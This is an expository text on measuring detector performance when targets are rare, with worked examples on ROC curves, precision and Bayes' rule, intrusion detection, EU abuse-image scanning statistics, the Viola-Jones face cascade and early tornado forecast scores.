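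With a rare target, very few pictures pass that test. Among 10,000 pictures with 100 cats, Detector D at a threshold of 3.30 finds about 10 cats and raises about 5 false alarms. Its accuracy is 99.05%, against 99% for a program that never raises an alarm. At a threshold of 2, it would find 50 cats and raise about 225 false alarms, and its accuracy would drop to 97.2%. Many users would gladly accept the extra false alarms, about five and a half for each of the 40 extra cats. For those users, a developer who tuned the threshold for accuracy, and so chose 3.30, would lose most of the detector's usefulness.

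If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold falls to 2.15, where Detector D finds 44% of the cats. If it is 99 times as bad, the extra weight on misses offsets the rarity of cats, and the best threshold is 1. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives a more extreme example, in which one case in a million is positive, a false alarm loses 100 and a correct alarm gains 1,000,000. The large gain nearly offsets the rarity of the target, leaving k at about 100, so the best threshold for Detector D would again be 3.30, although the target is 10,000 times rarer than the cats.

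Drummond and Holte, in *Severe Class Imbalance* (2005), argue that accuracy is only part of the problem. They judge a classifier by how much it reduces the expected loss compared with always answering "yes" or always answering "no", whichever is better. They show that when targets are rare, even the best possible classifier may reduce that loss very little. Detector D fits this pattern.

| Prevalence | Most accurate threshold | Cats found | Mistakes removed, compared with the better constant answer |
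|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 68% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 30% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 4.45 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

In Drummond and Holte's strongest example, the error rate is 10% on balanced classes, which is 80% fewer mistakes than always answering "negative" would make. The reduction falls to 50% when negatives outnumber positives by about 10 to 1, and to 25% at about 50 to 1.

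The shape of the score distributions matters too. Drummond and Holte repeated the calculation with a double exponential distribution, in which extreme scores are more common than under a bell curve. When the best classifier had a 20% error rate on balanced classes, it was no better than the constant answer once one class was about eight times as common as the other. With this distribution, the likelihood ratio stops rising beyond a certain score, so if the target is rare enough, no score is strong enough evidence to justify an alarm. Drummond and Holte also found that a practical method, which copies the label of the most similar known case, could make more mistakes than the constant answer at ratios as low as 10 to 1.

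A better algorithm can't remove this limit if the classes overlap. Drummond and Holte suggest changing the task instead. For example, rather than predicting failures of a single train wheel, they propose predicting failures for a whole axle, carriage or train, which are less rare and may be nearly as useful to know about. They also accept that the imbalance can be offset if misses are worse than false alarms, but when negatives outnumber positives 100 to 1, a miss has to be roughly 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Their argument doesn't apply to tasks where finding a few of the positives is enough, as in some kinds of search.

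### What the area under the curve measures

Researchers often summarize the ROC curve by the area under it, the AUC. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and a useless one has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC equals the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. If the threshold is set at one negative's score, the detection rate is the share of positives that score higher than that negative. Averaging this share over all the negatives gives that chance. It also gives the average height of the curve, which equals the area because the plot is one unit wide. Detector D has an AUC of 0.92.

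AUC avoids several of accuracy's faults. It doesn't depend on prevalence, and the always-positive and always-negative classifiers both get 0.5 when ties count as half. It also doesn't depend on the chosen threshold, so it can reveal a detector that needs only a better threshold, such as TruthScan in VendorBench-100.

AUC's weakness is that it averages over every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%, including rates that nobody would accept. Suppose Detector E gives pictures without cats the same scores as Detector D, but its scores for cat pictures have a mean of 3.16 and a standard deviation of 2. Detector E's AUC is also 0.92.

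| False alarm rate | Cats found by Detector D | Cats found by Detector E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 51% |
| 1% | 37% | 66% |
| 10% | 76% | 83% |
| 20% | 88% | 88% |
| 50% | 98% | 94% |

Detector E gives many cats scores so high that hardly any picture without a cat reaches them, but it also gives more cats very low scores than detector D does. Someone who can accept only 1% false alarms should choose E, which finds almost twice as many cats as D at that rate. The curves cross at a false alarm rate of about 20%, and someone who can accept 50% should choose D. *The Dinegentropy of Diagnostic Tests* (2020) states that a larger AUC means a better medical test provided that the curves do not cross.

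Detector E's scores don't rank pictures in the best order. A score of −4 is about two and a half times as common among its cat pictures as among the others, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma a user should flag such a picture before many that score around zero. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) shows that the best possible ROC curve always bulges upwards, while the curve from a badly ordered score may not. For Detector E, this affects only very low scores, where few users would set a threshold.

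The part of the curve where false alarms are rare has little effect on the AUC. False alarm rates below 1% cover only 0.01 of the total area, so if one detector finds every target at those rates and another finds none, that range adds only 0.01 to the difference between their AUCs. Yet the difference in detection would be decisive for anyone scanning millions of harmless uploads. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) raises this concern about programs that look for rare, unusual events, where users want a low false alarm rate because nearly all cases are normal.

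### Detection at a fixed false alarm rate

Many evaluators therefore choose a false alarm rate that users could accept and report the detection rate at that level. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) does this for a system that detects faked images and videos, and argues that AUC can hide poor detection at the low false alarm rates that content moderation requires. On the Deepfake-Eval-2024 dataset, the image detector had an AUC of 0.915 but found 58% of the fakes at a 1% false alarm rate. The video detector found only 24%.

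An entry in PANORAMA (2025), a medical-imaging competition, had a similar AUC of 0.906. It found 67% of lesions at a 10% false alarm rate, 24% at 1% and 6% at 0.1%. A hospital that saw only the AUC would not know which detection rate to expect.

The right false alarm rate depends on how the test is used. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) explains that screening tests need a very low rate, while a diagnostic test for a fatal disease can have a somewhat higher one if it detects many more cases. The paper describes two ways to focus on the relevant part of the curve. An evaluator can calculate a partial AUC, the area over a limited range of false alarm rates, or a developer can build the test to maximise detection at one chosen rate. Only the second method sets a threshold, which gives doctors a definite rule to use.

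Evaluators also need to choose the threshold without looking at the test results. *ArtifactBench* (2026), a test of programs that detect AI-generated music, uses a separate set of calibration recordings for this. For each program, it picks the threshold that detects the most AI music while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of the human-made calibration recordings. It then keeps that threshold for the test. It also reports results at each program's original threshold of 0.5, so readers can tell how much of a poor result comes from the choice of threshold.

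*Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, instead calculates accuracy at the threshold that best separates real from generated pictures in the evaluation data. This gives the highest accuracy possible with the detector's scores on those pictures. It is likely to be too optimistic for a newspaper or platform, which has to set a threshold before it knows which of its pictures are real. The paper acknowledges that accuracy depends on the threshold and treats AUC as the sounder measure.

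Moving an existing detector's threshold may take less work than building a new detector. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) argues for this approach in its title, where SOTA means "state of the art". Its experiments add a calibration step to nine existing detectors, including CNNSpot and UnivFD, rather than comparing them with a new one.

A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on one collection of photographs may give a very different rate on another. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) reports how often eight detectors of AI-generated images wrongly flagged photographs in eight collections.

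| Detector | Lowest false alarm rate | Highest false alarm rate | Mean of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAID | 0.2% | 9.5% | 3.9% |
| B-Free | 0.3% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| CO-SPY | 2.5% | 42.8% | 20.1% |
| Effort | 13.6% | 97.8% | 42.1% |

Even OmniAID, which had the lowest average, flagged almost 50 times as large a share of the photographs in one collection as in another. A platform that wants a particular false alarm rate therefore has to set its threshold using pictures like its own, and should recheck the rate when those pictures change.

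### Why ISIC 2024 scored only the top of the curve

In some tasks, misses limit the choice of threshold more than false alarms do. In 2024, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) ran a competition for programs that look for skin cancer in whole-body photographs. *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* (Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. A camera system photographed each patient's whole skin at once, and software cut out a small image of every visible mole or mark. The final test set had 370,704 of these images from 935 patients, and only 342 images (0.09%) showed cancer.

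The organisers scored the 2,739 teams only on the part of the ROC curve above 80% detection. They wanted to focus on thresholds with few misses, because a system that supports cancer diagnosis has to keep false negatives low. A program would get no credit just for being excellent at finding the most obvious half of cancers. False alarms also do less harm here than they would at the end of a diagnosis, because an expert then looks at the mark.

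The score is the area under the curve and above a horizontal line at a detection rate of 80%, so it can't exceed 0.2. Random guessing would score 0.02. The winning program scored 0.1726, or 86.3% of the maximum, so its false alarm rate, averaged over detection rates from 80% to 100%, was 13.7%.

Kurtansky and colleagues also report how many marks an expert would have to examine for each cancer found, from which we can calculate the false alarm rate at a given detection rate. To find 80% of the cancers, the winning program would send an expert about 14,100 marks, or 52 for each cancer found, with a false alarm rate of 3.7%. To find 90%, it would send about 30,200, or 98 for each cancer found, with a false alarm rate of 8.1%. Since its false alarm rate averaged 13.7% between 80% and 100% detection, the rate must have averaged around 20% between 90% and 100%. The partial area therefore depends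 heavily on the few cancers that are hardest to find.

Even this narrower score did not always rank programs in the order a clinic would. Some entries with a lower AUC than the winner needed fewer examinations per cancer at both 80% and 90% detection. The lowest numbers of examinations per cancer from any entry were 42 at 80% detection and 89 at 90%.

The curves of two versions of the winning program appear to cross inside the scored region. In finding melanoma alone, the full program had an AUC of 0.962, and a version that relied on measurements and patient information instead of images had 0.961. At 80% detection, an expert would have to check 212 marks for each melanoma with the full program and 157 with the version without images. At 90%, the full program was better, with 413 against 505. The test set had only 99 melanomas, so a handful of cases could account for these differences.

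The organisers also tried flagging the 15 most suspicious marks on each patient, out of a median of 243, instead of using one threshold for everyone. On this measure, the best entry found an average of 79% of the cancers in each patient who had any. This rule fixes the amount of work per patient in advance, which helps a clinic plan its day, but it also sends 15 marks from every healthy patient to the expert.

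### Detectors of AI-generated images at the default threshold

Developers of image detectors often leave the threshold at 0.5. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) examined how detectors perform at that threshold as AI-generated images become harder to recognise. Their dataset has 1.43 million images, some real and the rest made by 42 image generators. They wrote the prompts from descriptions of real images, so that detectors could not succeed just by recognising differences in subject matter. They then trained existing detectors on part of the dataset and tested them on other parts.

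The hardest part, Expert, contains high-quality images from 16 recent generators, with real and generated pictures that closely match in content and appearance. Gushchin and colleagues did not select these images based on detectors' mistakes, because that would have built the weaknesses of current detectors into the test.

| Part of REALIS | Average detection rate | Average false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
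| Validation | 72.1% | 16% |
| Test | 69.3% | 16% |
| Expert | 44.7% | 16% |

The average false alarm rate stayed the same while the detectors missed many more generated images. A lower threshold would catch some of them but would also flag more real photographs. The average AUC also fell, from 0.87 on the validation images to about 0.75 on Expert, so the detectors were worse at telling the two kinds of image apart on Expert, whatever the threshold.

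The detectors behind the 16% average differed widely. DMID, AIDE and LASTED each flagged less than 1% of the real images, while MaskSim flagged 41–43% and Effort 52–59%, depending on the part of the collection. Users would probably not consider these settings comparable, even though every threshold is nominally 0.5.

LASTED had an AUC of 0.81 on Expert but found only 12% of the generated images, because it scored almost every picture, real or generated, below the 0.5 threshold. It flagged fewer than one real photograph in 2,000, so its users could lower the threshold considerably before false alarms became common, while Effort's users would need to raise theirs.

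F1 at the default threshold ranked the detectors differently from AUC. Gushchin and colleagues calculated F1 with real and generated images weighted equally, so flagging every image would score 0.67. DMID had the highest AUC on Expert, 0.92, but its F1 was only 0.63. Effort came second on F1 with 0.68, despite flagging 59% of the real images. A reader choosing by F1 would prefer Effort, which barely beats flagging everything, to DMID, which best separates real from generated images.

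Some properties of an image have the same effect as moving the threshold. Gushchin and colleagues sorted the Expert images from freely available generators by attractiveness, as scored by an automatic program. From the least attractive fifth to the most attractive, the average false alarm rate rose from 8.8% to 16.0% and the miss rate fell from 58.4% to 45.0%, while the AUC hardly changed once each generator had equal weight. The detectors gave attractive pictures higher scores whether they were real or not, so with one threshold for all pictures, people who take attractive photographs are more likely to be falsely accused of generating them.

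The best detector also varied with the generator. FreqNet performed poorly on many generators but had the highest AUC on Kandinsky 5, which was among the hardest for the other detectors. A platform that knew which generators its users favoured could choose its detector accordingly, but it would still have to decide how many real photographs it was willing to flag.

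## What an alarm means when positives are rare

When harmful pictures are very rare, most of an excellent detector's alarms may be wrong, even if it flags only a tiny share of harmless pictures. The people who check the alarms see only flagged pictures, so they care about precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Precision depends on the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the prevalence of harmful pictures.

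### From two error rates to precision

Suppose a detector examines N cases, and the target is present in a share p of them. On average it raises p × detection rate × N correct alarms and (1 − p) × false alarm rate × N false ones. Precision is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms, so N cancels out:

precision = (p × detection rate) / (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate).

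This is Bayes' rule, the theorem that turns the chance of an alarm given a target into the chance of a target given an alarm. The rule is easier to use with odds, which here means the number of correct alarms for each false one:

correct alarms / false alarms = (p / (1 − p)) × (detection rate / false alarm rate).

The odds that a flagged case is positive equal the odds before the detector examined it, multiplied by the factor by which an alarm raises them. Detector A, the invented cat-finder, flags 80% of cat pictures and 5% of the others, so its alarm multiplies the odds by 16. The original 1,000 photographs include one cat picture for every nine others, so the odds after an alarm are 16 to 9, a precision of 64%. If only 1% of the photographs show a cat, the odds after an alarm are 16 to 99, and precision drops to 14%. Among 1,000 such photographs, Detector A would flag eight cats and about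 50 pictures without one.

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when its target is very rare. Suppose people upload a million pictures to a website, 100 of which are illegal. The website's detector flags 99% of the illegal pictures and 0.1% of the legal ones. It will raise 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is about 9%.

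| Prevalence | Precision of Detector A (80% detection, 5% false alarms) | Precision of the upload detector (99% detection, 0.1% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 64% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 14% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 9% |

A developer who tested the upload detector on equal numbers of legal and illegal pictures would measure a precision of 99.9%. On the website that installed it, about ten of every eleven alarms would be wrong, even though both error rates matched the advertised ones.

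The detector's accuracy on the million uploads is 99.90%, because it makes about 1,001 mistakes. A program that never raises an alarm makes only 100 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.99%.

An alarm can be strong evidence even when it is probably wrong. One upload in 10,000 is illegal, but among flagged uploads the share rises to one in eleven. A moderator who opens the 1,100 flagged pictures will see 99 of the 100 illegal ones, while nobody could open all one million uploads to find them. The low precision does much more harm if the website closes accounts or calls the police without checking, because it would then act against the people who uploaded about 1,000 innocent pictures.

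Bayes' rule also shows that reducing the false alarm rate would help the moderators more than raising the detection rate. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% adds one correct alarm and leaves precision at 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% raises precision to about 50%.

### From psychological tests to computer intrusions

Psychologists knew about this problem long before anyone scanned uploads. The standard reference is Meehl and Rosen's *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955), which deals with tests that clinicians use to classify patients. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to equate a diagnostic sign's detection rate with its precision. This ignores the base rate, which is how common the diagnosis is.

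Meehl and Rosen also held that an efficient test must lead to more correct decisions than clinicians could make from the base rates alone. For most published tests, they thought it difficult or impossible to tell whether this was so. Their standard amounts to comparing a test's accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, so the upload detector fails it despite finding 99 of the 100 illegal pictures.

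Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the argument to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. The example is a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day each leave traces in about ten records. If every ten records make up one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. One security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms.

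With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the officer gets about one false alarm a day. If the software also catches every intrusion, two-thirds of the alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of them, which Axelsson considers more realistic, precision falls to about 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so precision is no more than 2%.

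Axelsson concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions, limits an intrusion detector's performance. In the odds formula, precision depends on the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. Raising the detection rate from 70% to its maximum of 100% multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by only 1.4, while the false alarm rate may be ten or a thousand times too high. Axelsson therefore recommends judging false alarms against the number of intrusions expected, rather than the number of harmless events.

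The paper then compared published tests of intrusion detectors with the target of 70% detection at 1 false alarm in 100,000 events. Several had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, which would leave between one correct alarm in ten and one in a thousand. These included all the anomaly detectors in the comparison, which flag whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. Some other detectors came close to the target, including one that looked for known attack signatures and was the best system in a large evaluation for DARPA, the American defence research agency. Axelsson doubted that this result would apply elsewhere. Detection rates in that evaluation fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems. False alarm rates did not rise, but Axelsson suspected that this was because the harmless traffic had stayed the same between training and testing.

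The target of 1 in 100,000 depends on its assumptions, including probabilities that Axelsson calls subjective, and on how many false alarms people will tolerate. No one had tested that tolerance in computer security, so Axelsson relies on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggest that most people would lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false. An organisation with full-time reviewers can work with a much lower precision than Axelsson's lone officer can.

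A detector can also have high precision and still miss most positives. At Axelsson's site, software that caught only 10% of intrusions, with one false alarm per million events, would have the same precision as software that caught all of them with one false alarm per 100,000. The officer would trust the first program's alarms, but nine out of ten intruders would get in. The officer would also learn little from the absence of an alarm, because 99.998% of events are harmless with or without the software.

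### Scanning for child abuse images in Europe

Online services in Europe scan very large numbers of private files for images of child sexual abuse. European Union privacy law forbids monitoring messages without users' consent, but from 2021 a temporary exemption allowed companies to scan voluntarily. It lapsed on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted against extending it. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced they would continue scanning, and that they rely on other legal grounds. The EU has since agreed to restore the exemption, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“*.

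The exemption required companies to report their errors. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects the 2023 and 2024 figures from five of these companies: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo. All the figures in the table are from 2024, and the last comes from the German police.

| Figure | What it is a share of | What it measures |
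|---|---|---|
| Google: 0.54% | Items that the software flagged | False alarm ratio (1 − precision), judged by human reviewers |
| Yubo: 13% | Cases that the software flagged | False alarm ratio for new images and for grooming |
| Meta: 0.12% | Items that Meta acted on | Decisions that Meta reversed on appeal |
| Microsoft: 0.00027% | All items scanned | Items identified as abuse material |
| German police: 48% | Reports received | Reports that were not relevant under German criminal law |

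None of these is a detection rate or a false alarm rate (the share of harmless items that the software flags).

Google's figure comes from 1,834 flagged items, of which reviewers rejected ten. Yubo's figure is much worse, probably because its task is harder. Google's figure covers software that recognises copies of known images, while Yubo's covers software that looks for new images and for adults who approach children for sexual purposes. The Commission also reports an "accuracy rate" of 87% for Yubo's detection of grooming, and explains that moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 flagged cases. This measures precision, which excludes every conversation the software did not flag.

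Meta's 0.12% is harder to interpret. In 2024 Meta acted on about 1.5 million items, users appealed about 76,900 of those decisions, and Meta reversed about 1,800. The published ratio counts every unappealed decision as correct. But 2.3% of the appeals succeeded, and if the unappealed decisions had been wrong equally often, Meta's error ratio would be about 20 times the published one. They may well have been wrong less often, since people whose accounts held real abuse material have good reason not to appeal, but some innocent users probably didn't appeal either. LinkedIn reported an error ratio of 0%, which it calculated by dividing zero reversals by zero appeals.

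Microsoft had too little data to calculate an error ratio, but unlike Google, Meta and Yubo, it did say how much it scanned. It processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as abuse material. If those 26,000 include everything its software flagged, the false alarm rate can't have been higher than about three in a million, even if every alarm was wrong. That limit is compatible with any precision from zero to 100%.

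#### Why 99% precision is not a 0.1% false alarm rate

The same report mixes up these quantities when it describes a classifier for abuse images made by Thorn, an American non-profit. The Commission writes that the classifier can be set to a precision of 99%, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". The false positive rate cannot be calculated from the precision without the prevalence and the detection rate. A precision of 99% means 99 correct alarms for each false one. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, an alarm can multiply the odds that a file is an abuse image by at most 1,000, even if the classifier misses nothing. For both figures to hold, the odds before the alarm must be at least 99 to 1,000, so at least 9% of the scanned files would have to be abuse images.

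That may be true of a test set, but it is nowhere near the share Microsoft found. If a classifier with a false alarm rate of 0.1% scanned 9.6 billion items, it would raise about 9.6 million false alarms. If the 26,000 items Microsoft identified were all the abuse images there were, and the classifier found every one, its precision would be about 0.3%. To reach 99% precision, it could raise no more than about 260 false alarms, or one for every 37 million items. A company could avoid much of this problem by running the classifier only on files that already look suspicious for some other reason, because abuse images are more common among them.

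Software that recognises known images can reach such low rates. It computes a digital fingerprint, called a hash, of each picture and compares it with a list of hashes of images that people have already identified as abuse. For the most widely used program, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the Commission cites an estimate of at most one false positive in 50 billion. At that rate, scanning 9.6 billion items a year would produce a false match about once in five years. Google's ten rejected items show that reviewers may disagree with this kind of software more often than such an estimate suggests. One possible reason is that the software can correctly match an image that should never have been on the list.

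Hash matching achieves this by looking for a narrower target. It can only recognise images on its list and altered copies of them, so its miss rate for entirely new abuse images is 100%. A company could truthfully report an excellent detection rate for known images while missing all the new ones.

#### What the German police figures measure

Companies send what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, which passes reports on to the police in each country. Germany's federal police received 205,728 such reports in 2024, of which 106,353, or about 52%, were relevant under German criminal law, according to *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a statement from the country's interior ministry (BMI), federal police (BKA) and commissioner against child abuse (UBSKM). A Bundestag (2025) paper gives 89,336 relevant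 reports for 2023, when Germany received about 180,000. The proportion had hardly changed by June 2026, when Meister found that the police were still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month and that only slightly more than half were relevant.

Meister and Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party who had asked the government for the numbers, both describe the rest as false reports. That is fair from the point of view of the German police, who have to read them all, but it doesn't mean the scanning software is wrong half the time. The police judge whether a report points to a crime under German law, while the software looks for images that resemble or match abuse material. An American company can correctly find something that its own rules forbid but German law doesn't. Sweden likewise told the Commission that not all of its reports reflect crimes under Swedish law.

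The reports also don't come only from scanning private messages. Some concern grooming rather than images, and only 36% of NCMEC's 2024 reports about the EU came from chat, messaging and email services. The 52% is best read as the precision of the whole chain, from the software through the companies and NCMEC to the police, where German criminal law defines the target.

#### The missing detection rate

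The biggest gap is the number of abuse images that nobody flagged. The Commission explains that reducing false positives typically increases false negatives, and Google told the Commission that it monitors how much its tools miss, but the table of errors contains only false positives. To measure its misses in practice, a company would have to look through files its software had not flagged. If missed images were as common as those Microsoft found, the company's staff would have to open about 370,000 of these private files to find one. A test on a collection of known abuse images avoids this intrusion, but it shows only how well the software finds the images in that collection.

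The number of reports can't substitute for measured error rates. NCMEC's reports about the EU fell from 1.34 million in 2023 to 0.95 million in 2024, and those from chat, messaging and email services fell by more than half. NCMEC attributes part of the worldwide drop to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning. A service that stops scanning misses everything but raises no false alarms, so its error ratio in a table like the Commission's would look no worse.

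### Searching for faces inside a photograph

Rare targets also cause problems inside a single picture. To find faces, a program can divide a photograph into a huge number of small, overlapping squares of different sizes, called sub-windows, and classify each as a face or not. Almost every sub-window shows something other than a face, such as a wall or a sleeve.

*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes the best-known early system of this kind. The test photographs contained 507 faces and 75 million sub-windows, so about one sub-window in 148,000 was a face. A program that labeled every sub-window "not a face" would have been 99.9993% accurate.

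Viola and Jones's classifiers use simple features that compare the total brightness of neighbouring rectangles of pixels. One of the first features selected in training checks whether the eye region is darker than the cheeks below it, and another checks whether the eyes are darker than the bridge of the nose. A single classifier built from 200 such features found 95% of faces and wrongly accepted one in 14,084 sub-windows that contained no face. Viola and Jones called this compelling but not good enough for many real tasks. On 75 million sub-windows, those rates would give about 480 correct alarms and 5,300 false ones, a precision of 8%. The classifier took 0.7 seconds to scan a small photograph, which they thought was probably faster than any other published system, but adding features to improve detection would have slowed it down.

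#### How the cascade works

Their solution was a series of classifiers, or stages, which they called a cascade. The first stage examines every sub-window, and each later stage examines only those that all the earlier ones accepted. Only a sub-window that passes every stage counts as a face.

The rates multiply from stage to stage. If the first stage accepts 99% of faces and the second accepts 99% of the faces that reach it, 98% of faces pass both. The same holds for false alarms:

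overall detection rate = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ

overall false alarm rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

Here dₖ is the share of faces reaching stage k that the stage accepts, and fₖ is the same share for sub-windows without faces. Suppose a cascade has ten stages, each with a detection rate dₖ of 99% and a false alarm rate fₖ of 30%. The overall detection rate is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and the overall false alarm rate is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006%. A single stage would be too inaccurate to use alone because it wrongly accepts 30% of sub-windows without faces, but the ten together accept only about six in a million.

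On the 75 million sub-windows, this imaginary cascade would find about 458 faces and raise about 443 false alarms, so just over half of its alarms would be correct. It would make about 490 mistakes, while the program that never finds a face makes 507, so their accuracies differ by 0.00002 percentage points.

Each stage must have a very high detection rate, because no later stage can recover a face that an earlier one rejected. If each stage found 90% of the faces that reached it, ten stages together would find only 35% of all faces. A false alarm at an early stage does little harm, because later stages may still reject it. Viola and Jones's training method chose thresholds to keep total errors low, so they lowered those thresholds to miss fewer faces. Their first stage uses only two features. With its threshold lowered, it accepted every face in a validation set and 40% of the sub-windows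 without faces.

The cascade also saves a lot of computation. With a false alarm rate of 30% per stage, the program discards a sub-window without a face after an average of only 1.4 stages. The actual system had 38 stages and more than 6,000 features, but it computed an average of only ten features per sub-window. It processed 15 small images a second on an ordinary computer of the time.

Multiplying the stages' rates gives the exact overall rate only if each rate is measured on the sub-windows that reach that stage. Non-face sub-windows that pass the first stage tend to look more like faces than a typical patch of wall does, so they are harder for the second stage to reject. Viola and Jones trained each stage on the examples that had passed all the earlier ones, and they note that later stages have higher false alarm rates for the same detection rate. A developer who measured ten classifiers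 separately on ordinary sub-windows and multiplied their false alarm rates would probably expect far too few false alarms.

Adding a second check to the upload detector may improve precision less than the check's error rates suggest. If a second program had the same detection and false alarm rates on the flagged uploads, it would flag 98 of the 99 illegal pictures and about one of the 1,000 legal ones, raising precision from 9% to 99%. But the first detector has already misclassified those 1,000 legal pictures, and a second one trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes. A human moderator is more likely to make different mistakes, although a moderator who rejects a correct alarm adds a miss.

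#### Counting false alarms per image

The number of negatives in a photograph depends on how the program scans it. The smallest sub-windows that Viola and Jones used were 24 pixels square. In an image of 384 by 288 pixels, such a square has 95,665 possible positions if the program moves it one pixel at a time, and 24,073 if it moves it two pixels at a time. If the program mistakes a fold in a curtain for a face and merges overlapping alarms into a single box, the user sees one false alarm either way. But that alarm is about four times as large a share of the squares examined when the program moves two pixels at a time. Cazares's scanner for buried bombs had the same problem with sections of road.

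To evaluate a program that marks objects in images, evaluators can vary its threshold and plot the detection rate against the average number of false alarms per image. This gives a free-response ROC curve, or FROC curve. An ordinary ROC curve ends at a false alarm rate of 100%, but the horizontal axis of a FROC curve has no fixed end, because a program can draw any number of wrong boxes on one image. Radiologists find FROC curves useful because the curves match how they work. For example, a developer of software that marks possible tumours in lung scans might report the detection rate at an average of one false alarm per scan. A radiologist can then judge whether checking an average of one extra spot per scan is acceptable.

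The other common solution is to report precision together with the detection rate. Neither measure requires a count of correct negatives, so it doesn't matter how many empty squares the program examined.

Both approaches need a rule for when a box counts as correct. Evaluators usually use intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 in total, so the value is 0.67. The predicted box is a correct detection if the minimum is 0.5 but a false alarm if it is 0.75, in which case the object also counts as missed unless another box fits it well enough.

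Researchers now usually report average precision, or AP, for general object detectors. They sort all the boxes by the program's confidence, work down the list, and average the precision over detection rates from 0 to 100%. Suppose a collection contains two cats and the program draws three boxes, and the first and third on the list are correct. Precision is 100% when the program has found one cat and 67% when it has found both, so its AP is about 83%. On COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object, the main score averages AP over all 80 kinds and over ten minimum overlaps between the drawn box and the true one, from 0.5 to 0.95.

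AP does not count the millions of easy negatives that make accuracy meaningless here, but it still depends on how common the objects are. If an evaluator adds 1,000 photographs without cats, the program will probably draw some wrong boxes on them, and its AP for cats will fall even though the program has not changed. The number of false alarms per image would stay about the same if the new photographs are as likely as the old ones to contain something that looks like a cat.

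## Scores meant to replace accuracy with a better single number

People have been trying to replace accuracy with a better single score since 1884, when the accuracy percentage Sergeant Finley reported for his tornado forecasts drew three critical replies within six months. Several scores researchers use today come from those replies but now have different names.

### Three replies to Finley

Gilbert first left out the correct forecasts of "no tornado" and divided Finley's 28 hits by the 123 occasions on which a tornado was forecast, observed or both. The result was 0.228, but the same calculation for "no tornado" gave 0.966, so the score still depended on how common the event was. Gilbert therefore subtracted 1.82, the number of hits random forecasts would have scored, from both the 28 and the 123. That gives 26.18 / 121.18, or 0.216, and the corrected score for "no tornado" is the same.

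Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the forecasts and that somebody guessing at random had made the rest. Peirce's score, i, is the infallible forecaster's share. If the guesser says "tornado" with probability q, then

detection rate = i + (1 − i) × q

false alarm rate = (1 − i) × q.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

i = detection rate − false alarm rate.

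For Finley, this is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. For Detector A, it is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. Someone who copied the right answer for three-quarters of the photographs and said "cat" for one in five of the others would, on average, match Detector A's results.

Doolittle multiplied Peirce's score by a similar difference based on the forecasts: the share of tornado forecasts that came true (0.280) minus the share of "no tornado" forecasts that a tornado followed (0.009). The product, 0.142, is the square of what is now called the Matthews correlation coefficient. Squaring removes the minus sign, so a forecaster who was wrong every time would score 1, the same as a perfect one.

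In 1888 Doolittle also tried correcting Finley's own percentage for chance. Random forecasts with the same number of tornado warnings would have been right 94.74% of the time, and Finley was right 96.61% of the time, so he achieved

(0.9661 − 0.9474) / (1 − 0.9474) = 0.355

of the possible improvement. Doolittle claimed no scientific value for this number. His objection was to the averaging itself, and removing chance from such a mixed percentage "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent", as Murphy quotes him. Meteorologists nevertheless adopted the formula as Heidke's score after 1926, and other fields know it as Cohen's kappa, from a paper of 1960.

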